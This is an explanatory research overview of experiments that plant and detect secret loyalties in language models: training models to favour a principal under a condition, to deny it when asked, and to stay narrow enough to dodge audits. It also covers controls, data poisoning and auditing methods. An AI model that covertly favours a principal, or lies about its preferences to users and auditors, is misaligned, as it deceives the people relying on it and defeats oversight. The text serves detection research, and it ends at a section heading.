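# Experimental designs for detecting secret loyalties and hidden preferences in language models

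## What a secret loyalty is and why researchers plant them

A secret loyalty is a trained tendency in an AI model to advance one actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who use, run or inspect the model. Suppose a chatbot advises companies on which of five vendors' software to buy. The products are roughly equal, and the chatbot recommends each about equally often, except when the user works at a hospital or a bank. Then it mostly recommends one particular vendor and gives plausible reasons. If asked whether it favours any vendor, it says no. A person reading a single conversation would probably not notice the preference, because the vendor is a reasonable choice and the pattern shows only across many conversations.

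The principal is the person, organisation, state or other entity that the model favours, in this example the vendor. The activation condition is the feature a conversation must have for the favouritism to appear, here a user who works at a hospital or a bank. The loyal behaviour is what the model then does, here recommending the vendor more often than its merits warrant.

The vocabulary comes largely from Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, who count a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a principal's interests and nobody has told operators, auditors or users. Their own summary of the work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the tendency on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give a version that an experimenter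 can measure. Write A for the principal and c for the activation condition. Then a narrow secret loyalty is a shift in probabilities that depends on c:

- with c present, the trained model produces outputs favouring A more often than the untrained model does;
- with c absent, the two models produce them about equally often.

Lamerton and Roger also require that the model conceal the loyalty and that the behaviour cause harm. Harm is important to the threat but matters little when studying detection, and some experimenters deliberately plant harmless preferences for invented companies or soft drinks.

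*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on how a model might come to have hidden goals, describes two forms of loyal behaviour besides slanted advice. A model might work harder, or drop its usual restrictions, when it believes a task comes from the principal. Or it might think too well of the principal and trust the principal's word too readily. These forms call for different tests, because slanted advice can show up in any conversation on the right subject, while special obedience shows up only when somebody poses as the principal.

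### Backdoors, open biases and accidents

A secret loyalty most closely resembles a backdoor, which is a fixed behaviour that a model is trained to show only when its input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might train a coding model to insert a particular security flaw whenever a certain string appears. Joe Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker specifies a behaviour when planting a backdoor, but a goal when planting a loyalty, and leaves the model to work out what would serve that goal. To do this, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity to act, and judge whether acting would risk exposure.

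Some classic backdoor detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, look for the smallest change to an input that forces a given output, because a trigger works as a shortcut. A secretly loyal model that acts on its own reading of the situation may contain no such shortcut. However, the plausible beneficiaries of a loyalty form a finite list, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be nearly anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* very roughly estimates 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if technical insiders at the leading AI companies are included. Kwon concedes that checking one name on that list takes far more work than checking one trigger. An auditor can test a trigger with a single input, but testing for loyalty requires many scenarios and some way of telling favouritism from noise.

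Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum, from fixed-trigger backdoors at one end to general loyalties at the other, with their own models in between. Those models respond to a flexible condition, but the researchers chose the kind of behaviour in advance. Kwon's stricter standard requires a loyal model to choose its own means, so it is doubtful that these models are fully loyal.

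An open bias differs from a secret loyalty only in that it is disclosed. If a company publishes a rule that its assistant should promote the company's products, customers can complain, competitors can point it out and regulators can act. Kwon and colleagues think these pressures may be enough to control open loyalties, and argue for technical detection only when a loyalty is undisclosed.

Accidental preferences are the bigger nuisance for an experimenter because ordinary models have so many of them. *Value Leakage* (2026) documents models whose own preferences shape choices that they present to users as random. In many of the transcripts, the model deliberately picks an activity in its written reasoning, then suggests to the user that the choice was left to chance. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), every model tested slanted its advice toward its own opinions, and the slant was more than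 four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy. The experiment used only one English prompt template for each way of framing the request, so the effect might change with the wording. Models also favour some brands over others. To measure this, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, ask questions as different kinds of customer, such as a budget-conscious traveller, and record which names reach the model's top few. All these preferences are undisclosed, but none has a principal behind it, so an auditor who finds that a model prefers one brand of running shoe has not yet found a loyalty.

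A loyalty to a real principal could also arise by accident. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that a badly designed reward might lead a model to favour its developer's chief executive, or that a model might pick up loyalty to its makers from the many people and fictional characters who show it. Grok 4 may be an example, since in July 2025 it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Kwon and colleagues' definition depends on intent, but a model's answers don't reveal intent, so a behavioural test that catches planted loyalties should also catch accidental ones.

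### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

Kwon and colleagues' research agenda sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a single password or token to a model that assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful. The software adviser could sit at any of the four corners:

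| | One action, fixed in advance | Actions of the model's choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A password makes the chatbot print a set sentence praising the vendor | A password makes the chatbot look for any way to help the vendor |
| **Any conversation** | The chatbot adds the same praise whenever software comes up | The chatbot looks for openings in every conversation and picks its own means |

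The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor with a beneficiary. In the top right corner, defenders can still search for the password, but finding it will not tell them what the model would do next. The Phantom Transfer experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026), described in Kwon's essay, sits near the bottom left. They trained models on innocuous-looking answers written by another model that favoured the United Kingdom. The trained models named the UK when asked for a favourite country, with no password needed, but they did not scheme on Britain's behalf. The example for the bottom right corner is still hypothetical. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that would work at all times to advance one person's interests and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

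*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension. The research agenda leaves open whether current methods can build such loyalties at all. The experiments therefore mostly cover the less worrying loyalties in the table. These include the adviser from the opening example, which is triggered by a whole class of users and takes a single kind of action.

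### Why plant a loyalty on purpose

Suppose an auditor examines a commercial model for a week and finds nothing. Either the model is clean or the audit was too weak, and the silence alone cannot settle which. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model is loyal. Let d be the chance that the audit catches a loyalty that is there, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a clean model. By Bayes' rule,

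P(loyal, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

As an illustration, if p is 10% and f is zero, a clean result from an audit that catches nine loyalties in ten lowers the probability of a loyalty to about 1%. If the audit catches only one in ten, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 9%, and the week of auditing has produced almost no evidence. The value of a clean result therefore depends on d, and nobody can estimate d from models whose true state is unknown.

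Researchers get around this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that detection methods can be tested against the truth. They estimate f from clean models treated the same way. The essay on secretly loyal AIs also raises the possibility that defenders could learn what traces an attack leaves by running the attacker's likely procedure themselves.

One objection is that this work teaches attackers. In the discussion under the research agenda, one of its authors agrees and proposes publishing the planted models and the studies of them while withholding the method used to make them. Another objection is that a planted model may not resemble a real one. Commenters on *Three types of model organism* distinguish worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard to catch as anything real even if they look unrealistic, from organisms built to behave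 like the real case, which may be easier to catch. A low detection rate on worst-case organisms is a warning about the detection method, but it is little evidence of how often real loyalties would escape.

The practice is recent. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors, and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of detection, in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to find the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger introduced the first models built specifically to have narrow secret loyalties.

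That July the research group Apart Research ran a weekend hackathon on the subject. Its projects are small, and some were done by one person. In *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, a lone participant audited a model with a planted loyalty, supplied by the organisers. The model denied any loyalty when asked directly. The participant then gave it business scenarios that differed only in the company's name. It recommended strict scrutiny for the control company but excused the target company's market concentration. Accidental brand preferences are common, so a gap like that points to a planted loyalty only if a copy of the model without the loyalty training does not show it.

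### How researchers change a model and look inside it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting its weights to make the behaviour in those examples more likely.

Lamerton and Roger, and Sheshadri and colleagues, both do this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix W and use W + sBA in its place, where B and A are thin matrices they train and s is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. This saves compute, and the experimenter can also remove the adapter to get the original model back for comparison.

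Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. Preference training also uses answers the model should avoid, and lowers their probability relative to the good ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used both methods to make their models less likely to admit the planted behaviour. The preference method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), worked better, probably because it penalised admissions directly.

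To check that fine-tuning has not changed a model more than intended, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives the next token v probability P(v) and the trained model gives it Q(v), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln[P(v)/Q(v)],

summed over all possible tokens and averaged over many positions in a text. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the trained model splits it 60–40, the divergence is about 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Lamerton and Roger's models stayed below 0.006 nats on ordinary conversations. That is good evidence that they behave normally most of the time and poor evidence that they are harmless, since an average over ordinary conversations barely registers a change confined to rare ones.

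An auditor with black-box access can work only with a model's inputs and outputs. Besides chatting with the model, the auditor can use tools that force the opening words of a reply or have the model write the user's next message. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes each token. The activations may contain traces of a principal that never appear in the reply.

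### Five comparisons

An experiment on secret loyalty needs five comparisons because there are at least five ways to mistake something else for a loyalty or a successful audit.

1. Loyal model against control. A matched control is a model trained by the same recipe on nearly the same data, with the loyalty left out. In 2vane's hackathon project *LoyalLens*, the training data for the two models differ by only about 120 answer tokens. Even a looser control is useful. Before using AuditBench models, the experimenters in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fixed a rule in advance: the model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the lower confidence bound on its lead over an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Without the second requirement, a model planted with a habit of flattery could pass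 merely by being as flattering as most chatbots.

2. Right principal against wrong principal. If the software adviser is just as keen on a rival vendor when the rival's name takes the first one's place, it has learned to be a salesman and has no loyalty to anyone in particular.

3. Condition present against condition absent. The adviser should favour the vendor when a hospital asks and treat all five alike when a bakery does. Otherwise the training has produced a general preference, which is easier to find than the conditional one the experimenter meant to study.

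4. One training seed against another. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. The same recipe with a new seed gives a somewhat different model, and a difference between loyal and control models means little if two controls differ by as much.

5. Auditor's guess against the truth. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), where the planted preferences were for owls and for Fanta, a session counted as a success only if the auditor named the exact preference, and "the model seems to like animals" counted as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor submit ten guesses and accepted any one that matched, so success rates from the two studies do not mean the same thing. The auditors in *Distill to Detect* also knew beforehand that a preference was there to find. Such a test can estimate d, but it cannot estimate f, since an auditor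 with those instructions has no occasion to call a model clean.

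## Planting a loyalty in a test model

Before making any of these comparisons, an experimenter has to build the loyal model, which means deciding whom it will favour, what it will do for them, under what condition, and how to train it. Each decision makes some later tests easier and others less convincing.

### Whom the model favours

Choosing a real principal reduces the training needed. In the discussion under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a commenter points out that a language model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party are, roughly what they want and how a covert supporter would behave. For a fictional organisation, such as the commenter's invented pipefitters' union in Birmingham, the model would have less information to draw on, and its actions would be harder to predict. Kwon agrees that the model already has the relevant knowledge about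 a real principal, but thinks the hard part is getting it to pursue the principal's interests as a goal.

The drawback of using a real principal is that the model may already have opinions about it. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* (ShayanShamsi) plants low-stakes preferences for Coca-Cola and for Pepsi, and the original model may already have favoured one of them.

An experimenter can also use a real principal and withhold the name. xero91 did this for ten small models in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, at the July 2026 hackathon. Four of the models favour nation-states, two favour corporations, two favour ideologies, one favours a political leader, and one favours an AI company executive. Withholding the names keeps the release from promoting or embarrassing anyone, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the original model already favoured the same principals.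 The activation rates range from 50% to 100%, and all ten are multiples of one twelfth. This suggests that xero91 tested each model in only a dozen or so conversations, so most of the differences between the rates could be noise.

Using an invented principal avoids the problem of prior opinions, but the model's only information about the principal then comes from the training data. This is good enough for studying slanted recommendations, but it would be a poor way to study a model that infers for itself what its principal would want.

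### What the model does, and when

Harmful behaviour is closest to what worries people about secret loyalties, and it stands out because an ordinary chatbot would usually refuse. But harmful behaviour in a test could come from either loyalty to the principal or a general willingness to do harm. Training that weakens a model's refusals may make it help extremists of every kind, and small models sometimes help them without such training.

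Harmful replies can also be hard to grade. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each reply showed the loyalty, but it returned no verdict on 320 of 34,447 replies because their content triggered its moderation. Most of the verdicts that stayed missing were for conversations where the loyalty was supposed to appear. Lamerton and Roger calculate that this could have lowered the measured activation rate by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Harmful models are also awkward to share. In *sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton limits access to a test model for the hackathon's detection challenge to participants and safety researchers.

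A harmless preference is easier to grade and safe to publish. However, safety training doesn't particularly discourage a model from recommending one soft drink over another, so success with a soft drink is weak evidence that a harmful loyalty would be as easy to plant. xero91's models fall between a harmless preference and a harmful loyalty. They present the principal's position on one narrow topic favourably and don't disclose why.

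The simplest condition is a fixed phrase, since anyone can check whether a conversation contains it. Even then, the model may learn a slightly different condition from the one the experimenter intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a model trained to react to a reference to one RFC (a type of internet standards document) reacted to references to any RFC, but not to identically structured references to ISO standards.

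A condition defined by meaning, such as the user's politics or line of work, is closer to how a real loyalty would operate. It also allows a better test, because the experimenter can hold some cases out of training and check whether the loyalty also appears in those cases. However, the experimenter needs a reliable way to decide whether a conversation meets the condition, and enough data to train the model on where the boundary lies. If the condition is very broad, the loyalty shows up often, which makes it easy both to measure and to find.

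### Training on demonstrations

Lamerton and Roger chose a real politician, harmful behaviour and a condition defined by meaning. When a user shows extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act. They started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly available chat models, in versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Two other language models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, wrote the training data, which came to 60,237 conversations in three categories:

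- the user is extreme and supports the right politician, and the model encourages extreme action;
- the user supports the right politician but is not extreme, and the model refuses;
- the user is extreme but supports a different politician, and the model refuses.

About 65% of the conversations, or some 39,000, carry the loyalty itself. The refusals are there to make it selective.

Training on so much of this material could easily change how a model handles a request for a recipe. To prevent that, Lamerton and Roger added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the original model P and the trained model Q:

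total loss = loss on the demonstrations + 0.5 × KL(P‖Q).

They computed the second term on samples from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. This term penalizes changes that spill over into ordinary chat, but not changes that affect only conversations with extremists. Because training minimizes the total loss, the penalty pushes the model towards a narrow loyalty.

The penalty also means that the experiment represents only attackers who can add a term to the loss, such as an insider who runs the training. It doesn't represent someone who can only slip bad examples into a company's data.

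To measure the result, they had a third language model, Grok-4, write new conversations with types of users and writing styles that had been left out of the training data. Each activation rate below comes from 200 conversations that met the condition and had the right principal.

| Model | Activation rate (95% interval) | KL divergence on ordinary chat, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% (63–76) | 0.0019 |
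| 7B | 69.5% (63–76) | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% (63–76) | 0.0040 |
| 7B, no refusals in training | 77.0% (71–82) | 0.0052 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned data | 61.5% (55–68) | 0.0206 |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned data | 64.5% (58–71) | 0.0238 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned data | 55.5% (49–62) | 0.0239 |

The three main models all reached about 70%, although the largest has more than twenty times as many weights as the smallest. Larger models evidently did not learn this loyalty more reliably, so the training data or the test probably kept the rate at 70%.

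The true activation rate may be somewhat lower. The judge counted a conversation as activated if any of the model's replies showed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it missed no loyal conversations but wrongly flagged five others. Among conversations with the right user and politician, 12 of its 14 positive verdicts were correct. If that proportion held throughout, a measured rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 60%, though 14 conversations are too few for a precise correction. The models also activated less often, 40% to 50% of the time, in freer conversations run by an automated auditor that knew both the principal and the condition.

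### Diluting the poisoned data

In the last three runs, Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples (those that carry the attack) into much larger amounts of ordinary chat, and the loyalty survived. The activation rate shows no steady trend as the poisoned share falls, and the differences among the three runs are well within sampling error. However, the most diluted model activated less often than the undiluted 7B model, and their intervals do not quite overlap.

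In every run, Lamerton and Roger had the model see poisoned examples about 48,000 times, and they lowered the poisoned percentage by adding ordinary conversations. At 3.125%, the model saw about 1.5 million examples in total, counting repeats. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lot of harmless data doesn't remove the effect of a fixed amount of poisoned data. It doesn't test how little poisoned data an attacker needs, because that would require reducing the number of times the model sees poisoned examples.

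Kwon's essay cites work by Souly and colleagues, who planted simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion weights with as few as 250 documents. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the data. The same may be true of loyalties, but nobody has yet shown it.

The diluted models also drifted about six times as far from the original on ordinary chat, probably because the ordinary chat they trained on came from WildChat, where ChatGPT wrote the answers. A model that trains on hundreds of thousands of these answers will start to sound a little more like ChatGPT, whether or not it has a loyalty.

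### Whether complexity explains the slow learning

Lamerton and Roger also used the same kind of adapter to plant an ordinary backdoor in the 7B model, training it to declare its love for the politician whenever a particular odd sentence appeared. The backdoor began working abruptly between 640 and 832 training examples and worked every time by 896. For a while, the model also made the declaration on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, but this fell to 1% by 16,000 examples. The loyalty reached only 70% to 77% after the full file of about 60,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour.

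The comparison does support the paper's narrower claim that the adapter set-up itself is not slow, since the same set-up learned a backdoor in under a thousand examples. But the two tasks differed in more than the behaviour being taught. The backdoor's trigger was a fixed sentence, whereas the loyal model had to infer a user's politics and intentions from a conversation. The loyal model also had to learn to refuse many near misses, while a fixed sentence is either present or absent. And the loyalty had to overcome safety training, which does little to discourage the backdoor's output, a declaration of love for a politician.

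The refusals probably explain little of the shortfall. Excluding them raised the 7B model's activation rate from 69.5% to 77%, which is still well short of 100%, and the difference could be due to chance. The trigger may explain much more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a small Qwen model that completely learned a fixed-string backdoor with only a small fraction of its training examples poisoned, apparently by relying on particular tokens, which wouldn't work for recognising an extremist. However, that model was a classifier, so its output was as simple as its trigger, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the output either.

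Another hackathon result suggests that a conversational preference does not always need 60,000 examples. bookxd (2026), in *r2_data*, trained the same 7B Qwen model on 6,793 conversations to favour an invented software vendor. The model then recommended that vendor about 78% of the time to users from the industries in the training data. Naming a vendor is simpler and more innocent than encouraging an extremist, so this doesn't refute Lamerton and Roger, but it gives reason to doubt that a loyalty requires as many examples as they used. They track the backdoor's progress during training but report the loyalty's activation rate only at the end, so the loyalty may have levelled off long before the last example.

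A fairer test would change one thing at a time. One model could be trained to respond to the fixed sentence with the full loyal behaviour, and another to respond to an extremist with a fixed declaration. If the first learned slowly and the second quickly, the behaviour would explain why the loyalty took more data, and if the reverse happened, the condition would explain it. Kwon's view that a loyalty takes more data than a backdoor is plausible, but the existing comparison is weak evidence for it.

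### Demonstrations, descriptions and confessions

Lamerton and Roger made several versions of one loyalty. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instead planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger open model from Meta. One is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others include constant flattery, invented citations and hostility to AI regulation. This variety helps test whether an auditing tool works in general, but only 4 of AuditBench's 56 models have the secret loyalty.

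Every model plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Half the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations, as Lamerton and Roger's did. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had another model act it out in 3,000 conversations, and they added 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the trained model's other behaviour normal. The ordinary conversations serve roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty, but less directly. They show the model what normal answers look like, whereas the KL penalty penalises every departure from the original model.

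The other half of the models learned their behaviour from descriptions. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about imaginary evaluations in which researchers had observed a model called PRISM-4 showing it. After training on these documents, a model showed the behaviour when an instruction at the start of a conversation identified it as PRISM-4. To check that both methods had worked, the team ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

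Training on demonstrations gives the experimenter close control over what the model does and when. Training on descriptions doesn't require anyone to produce examples of the behaviour, but it gives the model an account of itself that it can repeat to an auditor. When questioned, all the models trained on descriptions frequently confessed, while most of those trained on demonstrations did not reliably confess, even before any training against confessing.

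Sheshadri and colleagues take confessions as evidence that a model is aware of its behaviour. If so, a model that doesn't confess may be hiding its loyalty, or it may never have learned to describe its own habits. None of the three categories in Lamerton and Roger's training data covers questions about loyalty, so when one of their models fails to name its principal, that may not be concealment in any strong sense.

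A model that confesses as soon as anyone asks is a poor test of an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained every model a second time to not confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or the preference method KTO. They included demonstrations of the planted behaviour in this second round so that the model would not lose it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession.

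Training a test model not to confess makes it more like the case people worry about, a capable model that hides what it is doing. But this training also adds a second trait, so when an audit fails, the reason may be that the loyalty was subtle or that the denials were well trained. Without the training, the loyalty is easier to study on its own, but the results overstate how well auditors would do against a model that hides it. bookxd therefore treats any detection rate for the vendor models, which were not trained to evade detection, as an upper bound.

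### A harmless loyalty to an invented vendor

bookxd's models, from One-Sided Gates, a project by two participants in the July hackathon, are a working version of the biased software adviser described at the start. The model recommends software for monitoring computer systems, and chooses among six vendors called Quillory, Sablewick, Harrowfen, Ostrel, Verrow and Calderwick. The loyalty is to Quillory, and the condition is that the user works in a regulated industry. The training data covered healthcare, banking, aviation and insurance, with pharmaceuticals, nuclear energy, legal services and defence contracting held back for testing.

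bookxd (2026), in *c0_matched*, explains that a harmless loyalty keeps the test from depending on the model's willingness to produce harmful output. The invented names make measurement easier too. A model with no reason to prefer any of the six should pick Quillory one time in six, or 16.7%, and a program can count the picks by searching each answer for the name. There is no need for a judge that might misread a conversation or refuse to grade it.

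The one-in-six figure assumes that the model doesn't favor any of the made-up names, but a model might pick one more often because of how it sounds. On the project's 59 basic test prompts, the version with no loyalty picked Quillory 17.2% of the time, which is close to one in six. The assumption is less safe for other prompts, because a vendor's share can rise by more than 40 percentage points without any loyalty when the prompt mentions a feature that the vendor advertises.

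One-Sided Gates used the same KL penalty as Lamerton and Roger, with the same weight of 0.5, and also reports results without it. On ordinary conversations, a model of this family drifted 0.845 nats from the original without the penalty and between 0.08 and 0.11 nats with it. If the original model were evenly split between two words, a divergence of 0.845 nats would correspond to a new split of about 95 to 5, and 0.09 nats to about 70 to 30. An auditor might therefore notice that a model trained without the penalty had been changed, even without asking it about software.

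Even with the penalty, the vendor models drifted around twenty times as far as Lamerton and Roger's main models. A penalty weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee a particular amount of drift, and experimenters need to measure the drift each time. The gap doesn't show that one loyalty was more disruptive than the other, because the two projects also differed in their training data, the length of training and possibly the ordinary text used to measure drift.

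The project also offers a small test of whether variety in the training data matters. The model trained on 6,793 conversations went through 1,157 training steps. *r2_rep* (bookxd, 2026) used the same number of steps but only 1,372 conversations, so its model saw each one about five times as often. When the prompt mentioned no industry, the first model picked Quillory 79.7% of the time and the second 59.3%. The first also drifted slightly less from the original model. Training on more distinct conversations seems to have planted a stronger preference with less drift, although this compares only one run of each on 59 prompts.

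Both figures also point to a problem with the training. A model loyal only when the user works in a regulated industry should pick Quillory about 17% of the time when no industry is mentioned, but the model trained on more varied data favoured Quillory by default. Mentioning a regulated industry made no clear difference, and the rate fell only when an unregulated one was mentioned. The training had planted a strong preference for Quillory without the intended condition.

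## Building a matched control

A model that recommends Quillory in four out of five conversations looks biased, but an experimenter also needs to know how often it would recommend Quillory without the loyalty. The matched control serves as the model without the loyalty, so any other difference between the two models could also explain the result.

### What a control has to hold fixed

Both models should start from the same base model, since different base models favour different brands even before fine-tuning. They should use the same adapter size, learning rate and KL penalty, if any, and train for the same number of steps, because longer training can move a model further from the original. The training data should also cover the same topics and names. A model that has seen the name Quillory a thousand times in training may produce it more readily than one that has never seen it, even if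 it wasn't trained to prefer it. The same writer, human or machine, should produce both sets of answers, or an auditor may be able to tell the models apart by their prose.

The five pairs of models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* meet most of these requirements. For example, one model ignores obvious dangers when its instructions say that nobody reviews its replies. If a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years asks where to stay for a marathon next month, the model discusses hotels without mentioning the health risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a good and a bad answer to each user message, and the control trained on only the good answers.

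Each control received about half as much training as its partner. The control was trained on about 3,600 examples and the partner on about 7,200, both for five epochs, or roughly 1,120 and 2,250 steps.

This could affect the main result. The experimenters trained both models further on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, changing only a small share of the weights, and the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control. Its longer earlier training may have made it easier to change, but that can't be the whole explanation. The experimenters also compared the five flawed models with one another. These had all trained for about equally long, yet four of the five readily learned their own behaviour but not the other models' behaviours.

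### Four comparators

Experimenters use four main kinds of comparator, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Comparator | Explanation it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned base model | The behaviour was there before training | Anything the fine-tuning did |
| A model fine-tuned on unrelated data | Fine-tuning of any sort causes the behaviour, for example by weakening refusals | Training on these topics and names |
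| The same recipe without the loyalty | The recipe or, if the data match, the topics and names cause it | Differences in the particular prompts and answers |
| A training set identical except for the answers | The prompts, topics or number of examples cause it | Side effects of the changed answers, and chance differences between training runs |

The ranking assumes that each control is as well matched as described. xero91 supplies a control for each of the ten loyal models, trained with an identical recipe but without the loyalty. These controls are strong comparisons if the loyalty data was replaced with neutral answers on the same political topics, but little better than models fine-tuned on unrelated data if it was replaced with general chat.

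Models with unrelated training are still useful as controls, especially to someone who already has several. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, ran models with various hidden behaviours on one fixed pool of 5,180 prompts. On the Harry Potter prompts, all the other models can serve as controls for a model with a Harry Potter backdoor.

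Haselhorst and colleagues also built a substitute control for each suspect model. They fine-tuned a public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. One suspect slanted its policy advice towards redistribution, but only when the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones on the measure of difference. Near misses, which were not supposed to trigger the slant, still scored 3.7 standard deviations above. The suspect's training data had included near misses, so part of the score probably reflects training on the topic. Haselhorst and colleagues consider this spread to related prompts useful because it can lead an auditor towards an unknown trigger, but it also makes a hidden behaviour harder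 to distinguish from ordinary training on the same topic.

### False positives on untrained models

The untuned base model needs no further training, and comparing the tuned model with it is a sensible first check on whether a planted behaviour took hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B against the original Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. The model with the secret loyalty to Russia was among the six that failed, so either it rarely showed a pro-Russian slant on the paper's prompts or the base model showed nearly as much.

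Testing a base model can also reveal that an audit produces false alarms. In the most generous of Lamerton and Roger's audits, an automated auditor knew both the politician and the activation condition, and posed as an angry supporter willing to take extreme action. Human annotators found loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of runs on the trained 1.5B model, 50% on the 7B and 40% on the 32B. They also found it in 70% of runs on the untrained 1.5B model. Without that control, the audit would have looked moderately successful.

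Nobody had trained that model to favour the politician. The behaviour the annotators saw was real, but it probably reflected the general tendency to help extremists that small models sometimes show.

The results are not strong enough to conclude that the training made the 1.5B model less loyal. Each model had 20 runs, with 8 loyal-looking conversations for one and 14 for the other. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time.

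Comparing the trained model with the base can hide a loyalty as well as falsely suggest one. About a third of Lamerton and Roger's training conversations showed the model refusing. Suppose those refusals cut the 1.5B model's general willingness to help extremists from 70% to 10%, and the loyalty then raised it to 40% for this one politician. The trained model would score 30 points below the base even though the loyalty had added 30 points. Researchers could tell these cases apart with a control trained on the same conversations, with refusals in place of the loyal answers.

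The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a detection. Lamerton and Roger ran a separate set of audits with fixed prompts, most of which tried to extract an admission. A reply counted only if it named the politician, the kind of user who sets off the loyalty, and what the model then does. Across all the models, the automated judge flagged 106 replies, and a hand check confirmed 71. None of the 71 came from the three untrained models, which each gave 150 replies at every affordance level. Checks like this should be blind, because a reviewer who knows that a reply came from an untrained model has a strong reason to reject it.

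Even an admission can be a false alarm if the standard for counting one is loose. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports a test of ten leading prompts on each flawed model and its control, with 100 replies collected per prompt from each model. A reply counted as a leak if the model acknowledged the flaw, described it clearly or offered a plausible cause. The flawed models and the controls leaked at indistinguishable rates. The prompts presupposed the flaw, so a clean model could produce a convincing confession by going along with them.

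### What training on a topic leaves behind

Even when the base model behaves well, a difference between it and the fine-tuned model may reflect only the topic of the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to recover that topic from unrelated text. The experimenters ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 samples of general text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and with the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke by starting a cake recipe.

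An AI agent with these clues identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But training a model to compare software vendors fairly would presumably leave traces of vendors too, so an auditor who finds them can tell that the model was trained on vendors but not whether it favours one. The traces mostly disappeared when the experimenters mixed unrelated data into the training, so an experimenter who does this for the loyal model has to do the same for the control.

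### The One-Sided Gates control

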